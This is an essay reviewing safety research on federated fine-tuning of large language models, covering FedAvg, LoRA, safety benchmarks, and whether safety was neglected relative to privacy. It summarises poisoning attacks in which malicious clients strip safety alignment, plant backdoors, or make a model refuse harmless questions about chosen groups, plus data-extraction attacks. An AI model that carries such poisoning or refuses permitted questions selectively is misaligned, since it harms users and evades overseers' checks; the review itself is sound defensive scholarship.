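# Safety in the Federated Training of Large Language Models: Why It Received Less Attention than Privacy and Performance

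## How a language model is trained on data that stays with its owners

Federated learning is a method for training one shared model on data that many parties hold, without any of them handing the data over. Each party (a *client*) trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A coordinator (the *server*) merges those changes into a new shared copy. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type on a phone is good training text for a language model but includes their passwords and private messages.

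Researchers have since applied the method to large language models, which power chatbots, under the name FedLLM. They first studied how well it protects private data and how efficiently it runs, and only later whether the resulting chatbot still refuses harmful requests, such as explaining how to build a bomb.

People use federated training because organizations such as hospitals and banks hold much useful text that they cannot freely share, and because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restrict pooling it (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*). Another motive is the scarcity of public text. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cited a forecast that high-quality public text would run out before 2026.

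### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model is a large collection of numbers, its parameters, that turn a passage of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Pre-training* sets those numbers by having the model repeatedly predict the next token in books, websites and academic papers. This stage takes the most computation. Wu and colleagues report that training a 65-billion-parameter model of Meta's LLaMA family on about 1.4 trillion tokens took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world but is poor at following instructions.

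*Instruction tuning* addresses that. The training data are now pairs, an instruction $x$ and a response $y$, and training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

Training raises the probability of each token of the response, given the instruction and the response tokens before it. The formula is the same whether the response is harmless, such as a bread recipe, or harmful, such as instructions for making nerve gas.

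*Preference tuning* usually follows. Each example now contains an instruction and two responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. Training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the other.

*Safety alignment* is training, by either method, that makes a model refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones without doing harm. In instruction tuning, the model is trained on harmful instructions paired with harmless responses, typically refusals. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) calls such pairs aligned data. The same procedure teaches the model to comply with harmful instructions if they are paired with answers that carry them out.

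FedLLM work nearly always leaves out pre-training. OpenFedLLM says this is because pre-training takes too much computing power and does not combine with the parameter-saving techniques that make federation practical. A federation therefore starts from a model that someone else has pre-trained, and the choice of model affects how to read a safety result. In their study of attacks, Ye and colleagues start from the pre-trained version of Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, so its later refusals come largely from the clients' data. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, start from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, so the concern is that the clients' data will undo that training.

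### One round

Before training begins, the server sends every client the pre-trained model. That model stays frozen: nobody changes its parameters. All the learning goes into a small set of added matrices (tables of numbers), and Noh and Baek describe the cycle, called a *round*, roughly like this:

1. The server sends the clients the current shared values of the added matrices.
2. Each client attaches the matrices to its copy of the frozen model and trains them on its own data.
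3. Each client sends its version of the matrices back.
4. The server combines the versions it receives into new shared values, which open the next round.

The server usually picks only a few clients for each round. In OpenFedLLM's general-purpose experiment, the server drew two of the 20 clients at random in each of 200 rounds, and those two each trained for ten steps.

The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which comes from McMahan and colleagues. In the form that OpenFedLLM uses, the server computes

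$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\,\theta_k^{t}, \qquad p_k = \frac{|D_k|}{\sum_{i \in S_t} |D_i|},$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients taking part in round $t$, $\theta_k^{t}$ stands for the values that client $k$ sends back, and $|D_k|$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds. It is an average weighted by how much data each client has.

Suppose a hospital holds 3,000 examples and a clinic holds 1,000, so that their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Take a single parameter that stands at 0.20 when the round begins. Training at the hospital moves it to 0.24 and training at the clinic moves it to 0.40. The server sets the new shared value to

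$$0.75 \times 0.24 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.28$$

and does the same for every other trainable parameter. Of the total shift of 0.08, the clinic accounts for 0.05 and the hospital for 0.03, although the hospital has three times the data. A small client whose training pulls hard can outweigh a large one whose training barely moves the model. And the weights depend only on how many examples a client holds, never on what is in them.

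Averaging two neural networks doesn't always give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did clearly better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this, so the server begins every round by giving all participating clients the same starting point.

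Other designs change this step by using robust aggregation (rules meant to discount outlying updates) or secure aggregation (cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server).

### Why clients send so little

A 7-billion-parameter model is a lot to upload every round. Most FedLLM systems avoid this by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed at Microsoft for centralised fine-tuning.

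Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of such a matrix $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the *rank* of the update. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so at first the product is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Training then changes only $A$ and $B$.

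The saving is easy to work out with the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as its example. A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 entries, about 16.8 million. At rank 8, the two thin matrices together have

$$8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$$

entries, one for every 256 in the full matrix. OpenFedLLM's own parameter count fits this arithmetic. It lists 6,738 million frozen parameters and 4.194 million that clients train and send, or 0.06 per cent of the total. That is 64 times 65,536, which is what two rank-8 updates in each of the model's 32 layers would come to.

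At two bytes per number, a client then uploads about 8 megabytes per round instead of the 13.5 gigabytes needed for the whole model. Wu and colleagues, citing a 2023 Cisco report, say that about 30 per cent of edge devices (phones and other small machines at the ends of a network) use 2G or 3G connections slower than 10 megabits per second. Even at 10 megabits per second, uploading 8 megabytes takes about seven seconds, while uploading the whole model takes about three hours.

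Hu and colleagues hypothesised that LoRA's low-rank update is enough because the change a model needs in order to adapt to a task is itself low-rank. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice. With LoRA, each client still has to hold the frozen model in memory during training.

### A few institutions or many devices

Federations of devices and federations of institutions use the same algorithm, but they differ in how much memory their members have for training. McMahan and colleagues described federations of devices, in which the number of clients exceeds the average number of training examples per client. A phone's data reflect one person's habits, and the phone takes part only while it is charging on unmetered wi-fi. A federation of institutions might consist of four hospitals, each with thousands of records and a computer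 more powerful than a phone. OpenFedLLM's training fits on a single consumer graphics card and takes one to two hours per client for 100 rounds, which a hospital can manage. Many phones do not have enough memory to train a model of this size.

In one OpenFedLLM experiment, four simulated institutions each held 5,000 examples from a different field: general instructions, mathematics, programming or finance. The jointly trained model had the best average rank across tests in the four fields. On the finance test, though, it scored 0.805 out of 1, below the 0.834 of a model trained on the finance data alone. Averaging lets all the institutions benefit from each one's data, but it also weakens the effect of that data on the model.

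The safety experiments are much closer to the institutional kind, and they too are simulations, in which researchers divide public datasets among imaginary clients. Noh and Baek use 20 clients with 1,000 examples each. Ye and colleagues use ten clients with 500 examples each in their main attack experiments, and the server picks three per round, so each of the three supplies a third of that round's average. In a round with 10,000 phones holding equal amounts of data, each phone's share would be 0.01 per cent. Results about what one malicious client can do in the small setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in the large one without further testing, though Ye and colleagues do test up to 100 clients while keeping the proportion of malicious ones fixed.

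### How researchers score safety and helpfulness

The most common safety test in this literature is AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Researchers give the requests to the model and measure the share of its answers that are safe, though their methods for judging safety vary.

The *rule score* counts an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal such as "I cannot". The *judge score* comes from MD-Judge, a classifier that labels a question and its answer together as safe or unsafe. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SALAD-Bench*, built MD-Judge by fine-tuning the language model Mistral-7B on labelled question-answer pairs, including some with questions reworded to get past a model's refusals. The *reward-model score* comes from a model trained to predict how highly a person would rate the answer. Higher is better, but this score is not a percentage and is often negative.

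These measures can disagree badly. Ye and colleagues applied all of them to two models that they had trained without any malicious client, one on LMSYS-Chat and one on WildChat, both collections of real conversations with chatbots:

| Clients' data | Rule score | Judge score | Reward-model score | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 82.88 | 66.15 | −1.72 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | 79.04 | 43.27 | −1.63 | 4.75 |

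If the rule and MD-Judge scored the same answers, at least 35 per cent of the WildChat model's answers contained a refusal phrase but still failed with MD-Judge. Those answers may contain an apology followed by the requested help, or MD-Judge may be too strict. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The WildChat model scores slightly higher than the LMSYS-Chat model with the reward model, but 23 points lower with MD-Judge.

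Work outside federated learning gives some reason to prefer a judge model to phrase matching. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that phrase matching detects refusals to some extent but is largely ineffective at recognising compliance, because it counts gibberish without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) bases its main results on a judge model and keeps phrase matching as a secondary check. Its judge is instructed to count useful harmful advice as harmful "even if it includes warnings or apologies". But the refusal study also found that Llama Guard, another safety classifier, often flagged nonsense as unsafe. When the rule score and the judge score disagree, the judge score deserves more weight. If a paper gives only a rule score for AdvBench, as Noh and Baek do, the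 absolute level of that score is less certain than its decimal places suggest.

HHH, short for helpful, honest and harmless, measures how often a model picks the safer of two options. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. In Noh and Baek's tests, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 99.6 on AdvBench but only 60.0 on HHH before any federated training, so a ten-point drop on HHH would bring that model down to about chance.

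A model that refused every request would get a perfect rule score on AdvBench but be useless, so these papers also measure helpfulness, mostly with MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, a model answers an open-ended question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. The attack study uses only the first turn, which makes models look more helpful than they would over both turns. For example, the FedAvg model in OpenFedLLM's general-purpose experiment scored 4.65 on the first turn and 2.03 on the second.

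## What safety means here, and how it differs from privacy, security and robustness

AdvBench and HHH test a finished model's answers, but a federation can fail in ways that neither test would catch. Suppose several hospitals train a chatbot together. If a patient's records leak to another hospital, privacy has failed. If a hospital secretly tampers with the chatbot, security has failed. If training collapses and leaves no usable model, robustness has failed. Safety fails if the chatbot advises a patient to take a dangerous dose, which can happen even when training goes exactly to plan.

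| Property | What has gone wrong when it is missing | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Someone learns what is in a client's data | Try to recover training text from the updates or from the shared model |
| Security | An outsider or a participant gains influence over the model that the others never agreed to | Simulate an attacker and measure how much of its aim it achieves |
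| Robustness | Training breaks down, or one client's errors spread to everyone | Add faulty or unusual clients and measure the model's performance |
| Safety | The finished model does harm when people use it | Give the model harmful requests and score its answers |

These definitions are close to those in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising. NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under a variety of circumstances, and a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The main difference is that NIST counts confidentiality as part of security, so stolen training data would be a security failure. The table puts such leaks under privacy because the reason for federated training was to protect data, not safety.

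*Responsible AI* is a broader aim that covers safety, privacy, security and robustness. It adds fairness, meaning that the model does not treat some groups of people worse than others, and accountability, meaning that someone answers for what the model does. NIST, which prefers the word "trustworthy", treats accountability as relating to every other property. Noh and Baek use "responsible AI" more narrowly to mean safe, ethical and harmless responses, a definition that does not require anyone to be accountable for the model.

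In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use intent to separate safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals with attacks. They compare this to sending a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals whether noise on the line has corrupted it. But an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so guarding against tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key.

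It is hard to classify failures by intent in a federation, because the server sees neither the clients' data nor their motives. If two clients train on the same abusive text, one to sabotage the model and the other by accident, they send back much the same update and do the same damage. Sorting by intent would count the first as a security failure and the second as a safety failure, whereas sorting by what fails counts both as safety failures and the deliberate one as a security failure too. Vassilev, in a presentation on NIST's website, similarly sorts attacks by outcome: loss of access to the model, incorrect output, loss of privacy, and misuse, such as getting round the restrictions on a generative model. Intent still matters for choosing a defence, because an honest client will run a filter that the server supplies but a malicious one can switch it off.

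### Keeping data local does not keep it private

Suppose the hospitals' chatbot repeats a patient's phone number to a stranger. This is a privacy failure, because the number would be just as exposed if the server had recovered it during training and nobody had ever used the chatbot. It could be mistaken for a safety failure because it happens while someone is using the finished model.

In federated training, the records never leave the hospital, but *TIGER* (2026) notes that keeping raw data with the client does not by itself guarantee privacy. An attacker who sees a client's update can sometimes reconstruct the client's text from it, an attack called gradient inversion. LoRA doesn't prevent this. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) describe an attack in which a malicious server tampers with the pre-trained model before sending it out, then reconstructs users' data from what they send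 back during LoRA training.

The attacker can also be another client. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four simulated clients train Llama models for 60 rounds, mainly on emails from the energy company Enron. The attacking client saw only the shared model, not the other clients' updates. The researchers gave the model the first 80 per cent of a training email and had it write the rest. They scored the result with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original wording the model reproduced in order.

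In the last ten rounds, 1.0 per cent of completions from the 1-billion-parameter model and 2.0 per cent from the 13-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95, which is close to a perfect copy. The researchers also took the 30 per cent of completions closest to the originals and checked them by hand for phone numbers, email addresses, names, dates and web links. The 8-billion-parameter model had correctly reproduced 14 of 84 such details (17 per cent) after three rounds and 44 of 118 (37 per cent) after 60.

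The 37 per cent applies only to the best reconstructions, and only to an attacker who already has most of the email. The average ROUGE-L score was below 0.2 for every model size. The Enron emails are also public, so some of them may have been in Llama's pre-training data. The rise between the third round and the sixtieth still suggests that federated training caused a good part of the leakage. The attacker also didn't always need part of an email to start from. When the researchers had a trained model generate text from only a start marker, about 10 per cent of the texts were more than 90 per cent similar to something in the training data.

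Sending out the model every round also lets an attacker compare successive versions. If a word has become more likely since the previous round, some client has probably just trained on it. An attack that used this comparison increased leakage by about 10 per cent on average in the test without any prompt.

Guo and colleagues treated LoRA as a possible defence rather than part of their main set-up, although most FedLLM systems use it. With LoRA, the two smallest models leaked little, but they also learned little from the data. The 13-billion-parameter model still leaked much more as soon as training began. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LoRA throughout and still extracted personal details. Five simulated clients trained a shared model on Chinese legal documents. One client, the attacker, followed the protocol but prompted the model with the phrases that come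 just before personal details in its own files. It recovered up to 56.6 per cent of the personal details that another client held and it did not. Names, addresses and birthdays were the easiest to extract.

*Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. With its standard settings, at most 1.4 per cent of the prompts taken from one client's data drew out text that resembled another client's, and on a classification task none did. The two results are compatible because the 1.4 per cent is a share of prompts, while the 56.6 per cent is a share of the victim's details that turned up somewhere among the answers to a great many prompts. An attacker who has a copy of the model can prompt it any number of times, so a low rate per prompt isn't much protection, but the attacker can't tell which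 client a given name or birthday came from.

Udsa and colleagues also compared federated training with ordinary centralised training on the same data. In dialogue, 3.99 per cent of prompts led the federated model to output training text, compared with 3.42 per cent for the centralised model. In summarisation, the federated model had the lower rate, at 0.43 per cent compared with 0.56 per cent. Udsa and colleagues found no clear evidence that federation reduces memorisation. Thakkar and colleagues had found in 2021 that it does, but they planted odd phrases in the data and checked whether the model repeated them, whereas the later comparison looked for ordinary training text.

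In Guo and colleagues' tests, differential privacy, which adds random noise to the updates, greatly reduced leakage but also made the model fit its training data less well. Encrypting the updates hides them from the server but doesn't prevent leakage through the shared model, which every client receives. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been safety-aligned leaked less than the plain version, but it still leaked. Safety training can therefore help privacy a little, but it doesn't replace privacy protections.

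### Training can go well and still produce an unsafe model

Now suppose a software fault makes one hospital send back enormous random values. The server averages them into the shared model, and training never converges. This is a failure of robustness, and it would also be a failure of security if the hospital had sent the values on purpose. The resulting model is useless, which the hospitals will notice at once, but it isn't really unsafe in the sense of the table, because a model that produces gibberish can't explain how to build a bomb.

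People who check only that a model is learning and giving helpful answers are unlikely to notice if it becomes less safe. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes a way to detect harmful updates, but it first measures what happens without a defence when a fifth of the clients train on harmful data. Across four combinations of datasets, Llama3.1-8B's safety score from the judge fell by between 43 and 60 points. Its first-turn MT-Bench score, which measures helpfulness, changed by less than half a point and rose in one combination.

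This kind of failure can happen without an attacker or a leak of anyone's text. A well-meaning client may have a mailbox full of abuse, perhaps because other people keep sending it. Noh and Baek expect such cases because clients' data come from real, unfiltered conversations. They confirmed in experiments that harmful text in clients' data makes the shared model less safe.

This could be called a robustness failure, because one client's problem has spread to everyone and the table counts the spread of errors as a robustness failure. But there was no error in the training. The model learned to predict the responses in the data, and better convergence would make it more abusive. The case is best treated as a safety failure, and it shows why a federation needs more than protection against attackers and faulty machines.

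### Harm that a safety score misses

The other two cases involve harm that a test like AdvBench can't detect. Noh and Baek give the example of a user who asks, "Is it a good time to buy Company A's stock?" and a model that strongly recommends the shares without mentioning any risks. They count this response as harmful and say it can occur without any bad intent.

The question is harmless, and refusing it would be unhelpful. A good answer would set out the risks. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model could regularly give one-sided advice like this and still get a perfect score. The user might lose their savings, and NIST's definition of safety covers property, so this is arguably a safety failure. It is more clearly a failure of honesty, which comes under responsible AI.

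It also raises the question of accountability. Suppose the recommendation stems from training data supplied by a broker who owns shares in Company A. NIST suggests recording where training data came from and tracing a system's decisions to particular parts of it. In a federation, nobody can investigate the user's complaint, because the server holds no data to trace. If the server uses secure aggregation, it can't even tell which client's update pushed the model towards the recommendation.

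In the last case, an attacker makes a model refuse questions on a topic that it should answer. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) showed that an attacker can do this by misusing safety alignment. In centralised training, four models learned to refuse 88 to 91 per cent of harmless requests about the chosen group or topic, such as men, lawyers or the US Democratic Party, but only about 2 per cent of other harmless requests. The models remained generally helpful and safe.

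The attack also worked in federated training with only one malicious client. It got past several methods meant to catch or discount harmful updates, including a form of Krum.

Refusing to answer some people but not others is discrimination, even though a refusal looks harmless. Al Mamun and colleagues measured it as the difference between groups in the rate of positive outcomes. The difference was 23 percentage points for a medical chatbot that refused patients of one ethnicity, as it would be if the chatbot answered 95% of questions from one group and 72% from another. It was 27 points for a model that screened job applications and was biased against graduates of one university.

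Security has failed here because a participant gained influence over the model, and fairness has failed too. Safety has also failed by the definition in the table, because a patient who can't get medical information may well come to harm. Yet the safety score stays high. With the rule score, the extra refusals could only count in the model's favour. Finding the problem requires a different test, which involves asking the same harmless question on behalf of different groups and comparing the answers.

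### Why attention to safety is hard to count

FedLLM researchers do not agree on what these words mean. They have classified one failure, the recovery of clients' data, under at least three headings. Sami and colleagues present their attack as a problem of "robustness" against a malicious server. In *FedShield-LLM*, Mia and Amini (2025) call their system "secure", meaning mainly that it encrypts the updates so that nobody can infer a client's data from them. *FedSecurity* (2023), an early benchmark of attacks and defences, covers both the reconstruction of training data and model poisoning.

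*SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) treats data protection as part of safety. It names four "pillars" of safety for language models: privacy, security, misinformation and adversarial robustness. Its tests cover all four, measuring how well an attacker can reconstruct data from updates, how often a hidden trigger planted by malicious clients works, how often the model makes false claims, and how much the model's accuracy drops when someone deliberately rewords the input.

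None of these tests checks whether the model refuses harmful requests. The paper does report 98.0 per cent accuracy in detecting harmful content, but that figure comes from an adapted version of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of computer network traffic made for testing intrusion detectors. It is therefore very little help in predicting what a chatbot will say.

Terms can also vary within a single paper. Tao and colleagues use "safety" in their title, but in the abstract they write that "security" in open federated environments remains underexplored and that their method improves "robustness" against malicious clients. All three words refer to the same experiments, in which they score the model's answers to AdvBench. The confusion also occurs outside federated learning. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety, while they would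 mostly call it security.

This makes it hard to measure attention by searching for a word. A search of titles for "safe" would find SafeLM, which does not test refusals, and would miss Al Mamun and colleagues' attack on safety alignment. Researchers' own statements don't resolve the problem either. Noh and Baek call responsible AI underexplored, Sami and colleagues say the same of robustness against a malicious server, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe the privacy weaknesses of FedLLM as largely unexplored. Authors have a reason to describe their own topic as neglected. They also divide up the field differently, so their claims can't be added together or easily compared.

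Classifying papers by what they measure is more reliable than going by their titles. A paper is about safety if it scores the trained model's answers to harmful requests, and about privacy if it tests whether a client's text can be recovered. This rule would put Safe-FedLLM under safety, and FedShield-LLM and MineGrad under privacy. It would still miss some safety work, because research on one-sided financial advice or selective refusal can concern real harm to users without involving harmful requests.

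## How much attention safety has received

Researchers who study the safety of FedLLM often say that their field has neglected it. Tao and colleagues, for example, write that most earlier work tried to make federated training more efficient. For "neglected" to be fair, three things would have to be true:

- Early frameworks and surveys left safety out.
- Researchers were late to start dedicated work on safety.
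- Safety is still a small share of research on FedLLM.

Most surveys left safety out, but OpenFedLLM, a well-known framework from February 2024, included it. The first study dedicated to safety came about a year after the first work on federated instruction tuning, which is not a long delay. Safety probably makes up a small share of the research, although the most detailed count of FedLLM papers has no separate category for it.

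### What the surveys cover

Wu and colleagues first posted their survey of federated fine-tuning in March 2025 and revised it in February 2026, 20 months after Ye and colleagues showed that malicious clients could undo a model's safety alignment. The survey organises the field around four challenges: the cost of sending updates, differences between clients' data, limited memory and limited computing power. Several of its tables mark which of these challenges each method addresses. A defence that kept a model from learning harmful answers would get no ticks in these tables.

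A table in the survey compares it with 20 earlier surveys on six features: privacy, language models, efficiency, benchmarks, applications and future directions. The table has no column for safety, so it doesn't show whether any of the 20 covered the topic.

Wu and colleagues' tables of benchmarks are more telling, because they are meant to help researchers decide what to test. The tables list more than 130 benchmarks for general ability, long documents, finance, medicine, programming, mathematics and law. Wu and colleagues don't describe any of them as a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the list includes neither AdvBench nor HHH. One group of general benchmarks has "alignment" in its heading, but its tests mostly check whether a model handles unusual or reworded input, knows about the world and follows complicated instructions.

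A few of the benchmarks come closer to measuring safety. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. In MultiMedQA, experts rate medical answers for factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Wu and colleagues call safety critical in healthcare, but they treat it as a requirement of medical applications, not as something that federated training might damage in any model.

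They also recommend about 70 datasets for instruction tuning and describe none of them as safety data. A researcher who built a federation from these lists could train and test a chatbot without giving it a harmful request.

Wu and colleagues end with five directions for future research, one of which is "model security". By this they mainly mean stopping clients from copying a valuable model and helping clients install open models securely. To show how valuable these models can be, they cite the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra ($191 million) and GPT-4 ($78 million). They also warn that a compromised client could spread a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) to the shared model. The other four directions are cooperation between large and small models, models that handle images and sound, learning from data that change over time, and using less memory.

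A survey of fine-tuning methods is bound to be mostly about making fine-tuning work. Wu and colleagues also cover some related research where a reader might not look for it, such as in their section on recommendation systems, which discusses FedBis and FedBiscuit, two methods for training on human preferences held by different clients. The survey is therefore good evidence of what they thought a newcomer to the field should know, but weaker evidence of what researchers have done.

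Other surveys have similar priorities. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *Federated Large Language Models* that research has mainly addressed feasibility, or whether clients have the resources to train such large models. They rated nine surveys from 2023 and 2024 and found that all nine dealt with feasibility, while five had nothing relevant on security.

More attention to security would not necessarily mean more attention to safety. Jiang, Luo and colleagues set out to give security more space, and they expect future research to do the same. But their introduction describes the damage from attacks as slower or failed training, worse performance, and wrong results on particular data. A model that trains normally and then explains how to build a bomb doesn't fit any of these well.

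*A Survey: Towards Privacy and Security in Mobile Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups federated research under frameworks, privacy, efficiency and differences between clients. It mentions a chatbot producing offensive content, but the cause in that example is an attacker who alters a user's message, not the training. *Toward Federated Large Language Models* (2025) presents the risks mainly as a problem of balancing privacy and robustness. The subtitle of *Recent Advances in Federated Learning Driven Large Language Models* (2024) lists architecture, performance and security.

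*Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (2024) is a partial exception, because trustworthiness is one of its three main themes, along with efficiency and adaptability. Trustworthiness could include safety, but the term is broad in federated learning. *FedML* (2020), which presents a software library, sorts the field's papers by topic and puts privacy, attacks, fairness and client incentives under trustworthiness.

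### What the frameworks test

Frameworks may matter more than surveys, because researchers tend to run the tests that come with their software. If early frameworks had lacked safety tests, each research group would have had to add its own.

OpenFedLLM is the best evidence against the claim that safety was missing from the start. Besides instruction tuning, it covered "value alignment", in which clients use preference tuning to bring a model closer to human values. It also included the AdvBench and HHH tests. Noh and Baek later used both. Ye and colleagues used AdvBench, as did Tao and colleagues.

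OpenFedLLM studied value alignment as a way for clients to improve a model together. Four months later, Ye and colleagues studied whether some clients could make such a model less safe. OpenFedLLM therefore gave researchers a way to measure safety before anyone had shown how badly federated training could damage it.

Three surveys describe OpenFedLLM without mentioning its value alignment or safety tests. Xu and colleagues present it as an example of collaborative instruction tuning that makes training more efficient. In their section on finance, Wu and colleagues describe it as a way to train on private data and report that its financial models did better than GPT-4. *When Federated Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Jiang, You and colleagues, 2026) mentions it as a framework for measuring performance. The surveys probably understate the attention the field gave to safety, since at least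 one framework included more safety work than they report.

OpenFedLLM may still have been unusual. Jiang, You and colleagues describe another framework, FederatedScope-LLM, only as a tool for standardising federated training and measuring performance. They also describe VFLAIR-LLM, a benchmark for systems that split a model between the client and the server. It measures how the choice of where to split the model affects communication delays and performance. These measurements don't show whether the model refuses harmful requests.

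Jiang, You and colleagues found only five papers on toolkits and benchmarks and concluded that the field lacks standard ways to evaluate models. With so few tools, the tests included in one framework can influence many later studies. Including AdvBench in a framework early on made it easier for later researchers to compare results. It may also have encouraged them to treat safety as the refusal of obviously harmful requests, which leaves out problems such as one-sided financial advice.

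### When the research appeared

Whether safety research began late depends on the date it is measured from. McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging in 2016, eight years before Ye and colleagues' attack. But early federated models recognised digits or predicted the next word on a phone keyboard. Nobody had trained them to refuse harmful requests, so they had no safety alignment to lose.

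A fairer starting point is May 2023, when *Towards Building the Federated GPT* introduced FedIT, an early method for federated instruction tuning. Ye and colleagues posted their attack 13 months later and described it as the first to show that safety alignment is vulnerable in this kind of training. Measured from FedIT, research on privacy and efficiency had only a short head start over research on safety.

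Earlier sections did not cover two of the main steps since then. PluralLLM, which Jiang, You and colleagues discuss, aligns a model with groups of people who want different things from it. *FedDetox* (2026) presents a method for aligning small language models by cleaning the training data on each client's device.

| Date | Work | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | FedIT | Federated instruction tuning |
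| February 2024 | OpenFedLLM | Preference tuning by clients, with AdvBench and HHH as tests |
| June 2024 | Ye and colleagues | An attack on safety alignment by malicious clients, and a way for the server to repair the model |
| February 2025 | Noh and Baek | Two defences against harmful text in honest clients' data |
| March 2025 | PluralLLM | Alignment with groups that have different preferences |
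| August 2025 | Al Mamun and colleagues | An attack that makes a model refuse harmless questions on a chosen topic |
| January 2026 | Tao and colleagues | Detection of malicious clients from their LoRA updates |
| April 2026 | *FedDetox* | Cleaning of training data on clients' devices |
| April 2026 | Mohammad and Bayazıt | Tests of truthfulness and of resistance to deliberately altered input |

These dates are for the first public versions. Tao and colleagues' paper later appeared at the July 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the main conferences on language technology. By then, work on FedLLM safety had reached a mainstream audience.

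Researchers had also begun to build on each other's work. In August 2025, Al Mamun and colleagues could already write that alignment research in federated learning "typically assumes" that clients do safety training as part of instruction tuning. *FedDetox* cites Ye and colleagues' attack, the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety. In 2023, researchers had none of this federated safety work to build on.

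The table defines safety broadly, and a stricter definition would shorten it. Mohammad and Bayazıt, for example, test honesty but not refusals. On TruthfulQA, where a model has to pick the true answer from several options, their method raised accuracy from 31.2 to 46.1 per cent. Accuracy rose from 18.9 to 37.1 per cent on questions about conspiracies and politics, and from 24.1 to 41.2 per cent on health and medicine. These are large gains, but the model still gets more than half of the questions wrong. A count of only refusal tests would leave this paper out, although false medical advice can harm people.

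The table also mixes papers entirely about federated training with one, by Al Mamun and colleagues, that is mostly about centralised training. Testing an attack in a federation as well takes less work than a dedicated study, but it shows that people who work on the safety of language models in general had started to take an interest in federation.

### Why "underexplored" is weak evidence

Noh and Baek wrote in February 2025 that responsible AI "remains underexplored" in FedLLM. They kept the phrase when they revised their paper in May 2026. Several of the papers in the table had come out in the meantime.

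Tao and colleagues use the same two words in July 2026, but only about security. In the introduction to the January version of their paper, they call protection against malicious clients an urgent research priority. A topic can be both urgent and underexplored, but this one had already received some attention. The FedSecurity benchmark dates from 2023, and Ye and colleagues proposed a defence in June 2024.

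The phrase may still be accurate in both papers. A topic could go from one paper to ten and remain underexplored if it raises a hundred open questions. But no particular number of papers would make the statement false, so authors can repeat it for years while the research grows.

Claims to be first can be just as hard to test. Wu and colleagues call their survey the first comprehensive one on the federated fine-tuning of language models, although their table includes five earlier surveys that cover both privacy and language models. They may well be right if "comprehensive" and "fine-tuning" are read strictly, but because their claim depends on that reading, it doesn't measure how much others have done.

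The statements that describe a whole field are somewhat more useful. When Jiang, Luo and colleagues say that most research has been about feasibility, they are summarising papers they reviewed, and the statement doesn't make a new method look more original. It still isn't neutral, because it helps to justify a survey that emphasises robustness and security.

### Counting the papers

A count of papers by topic would be better evidence than these statements. The developers of FedML published one in July 2020, before anyone was using federated learning to fine-tune chatbots. It covers 493 entries in a public list of federated learning papers. Privacy accounts for 35 of them (7 per cent), attacks for 43 (9 per cent) and fairness for four (less than 1 per cent). Wireless communication and cloud computing account for 71, twice as many as privacy.

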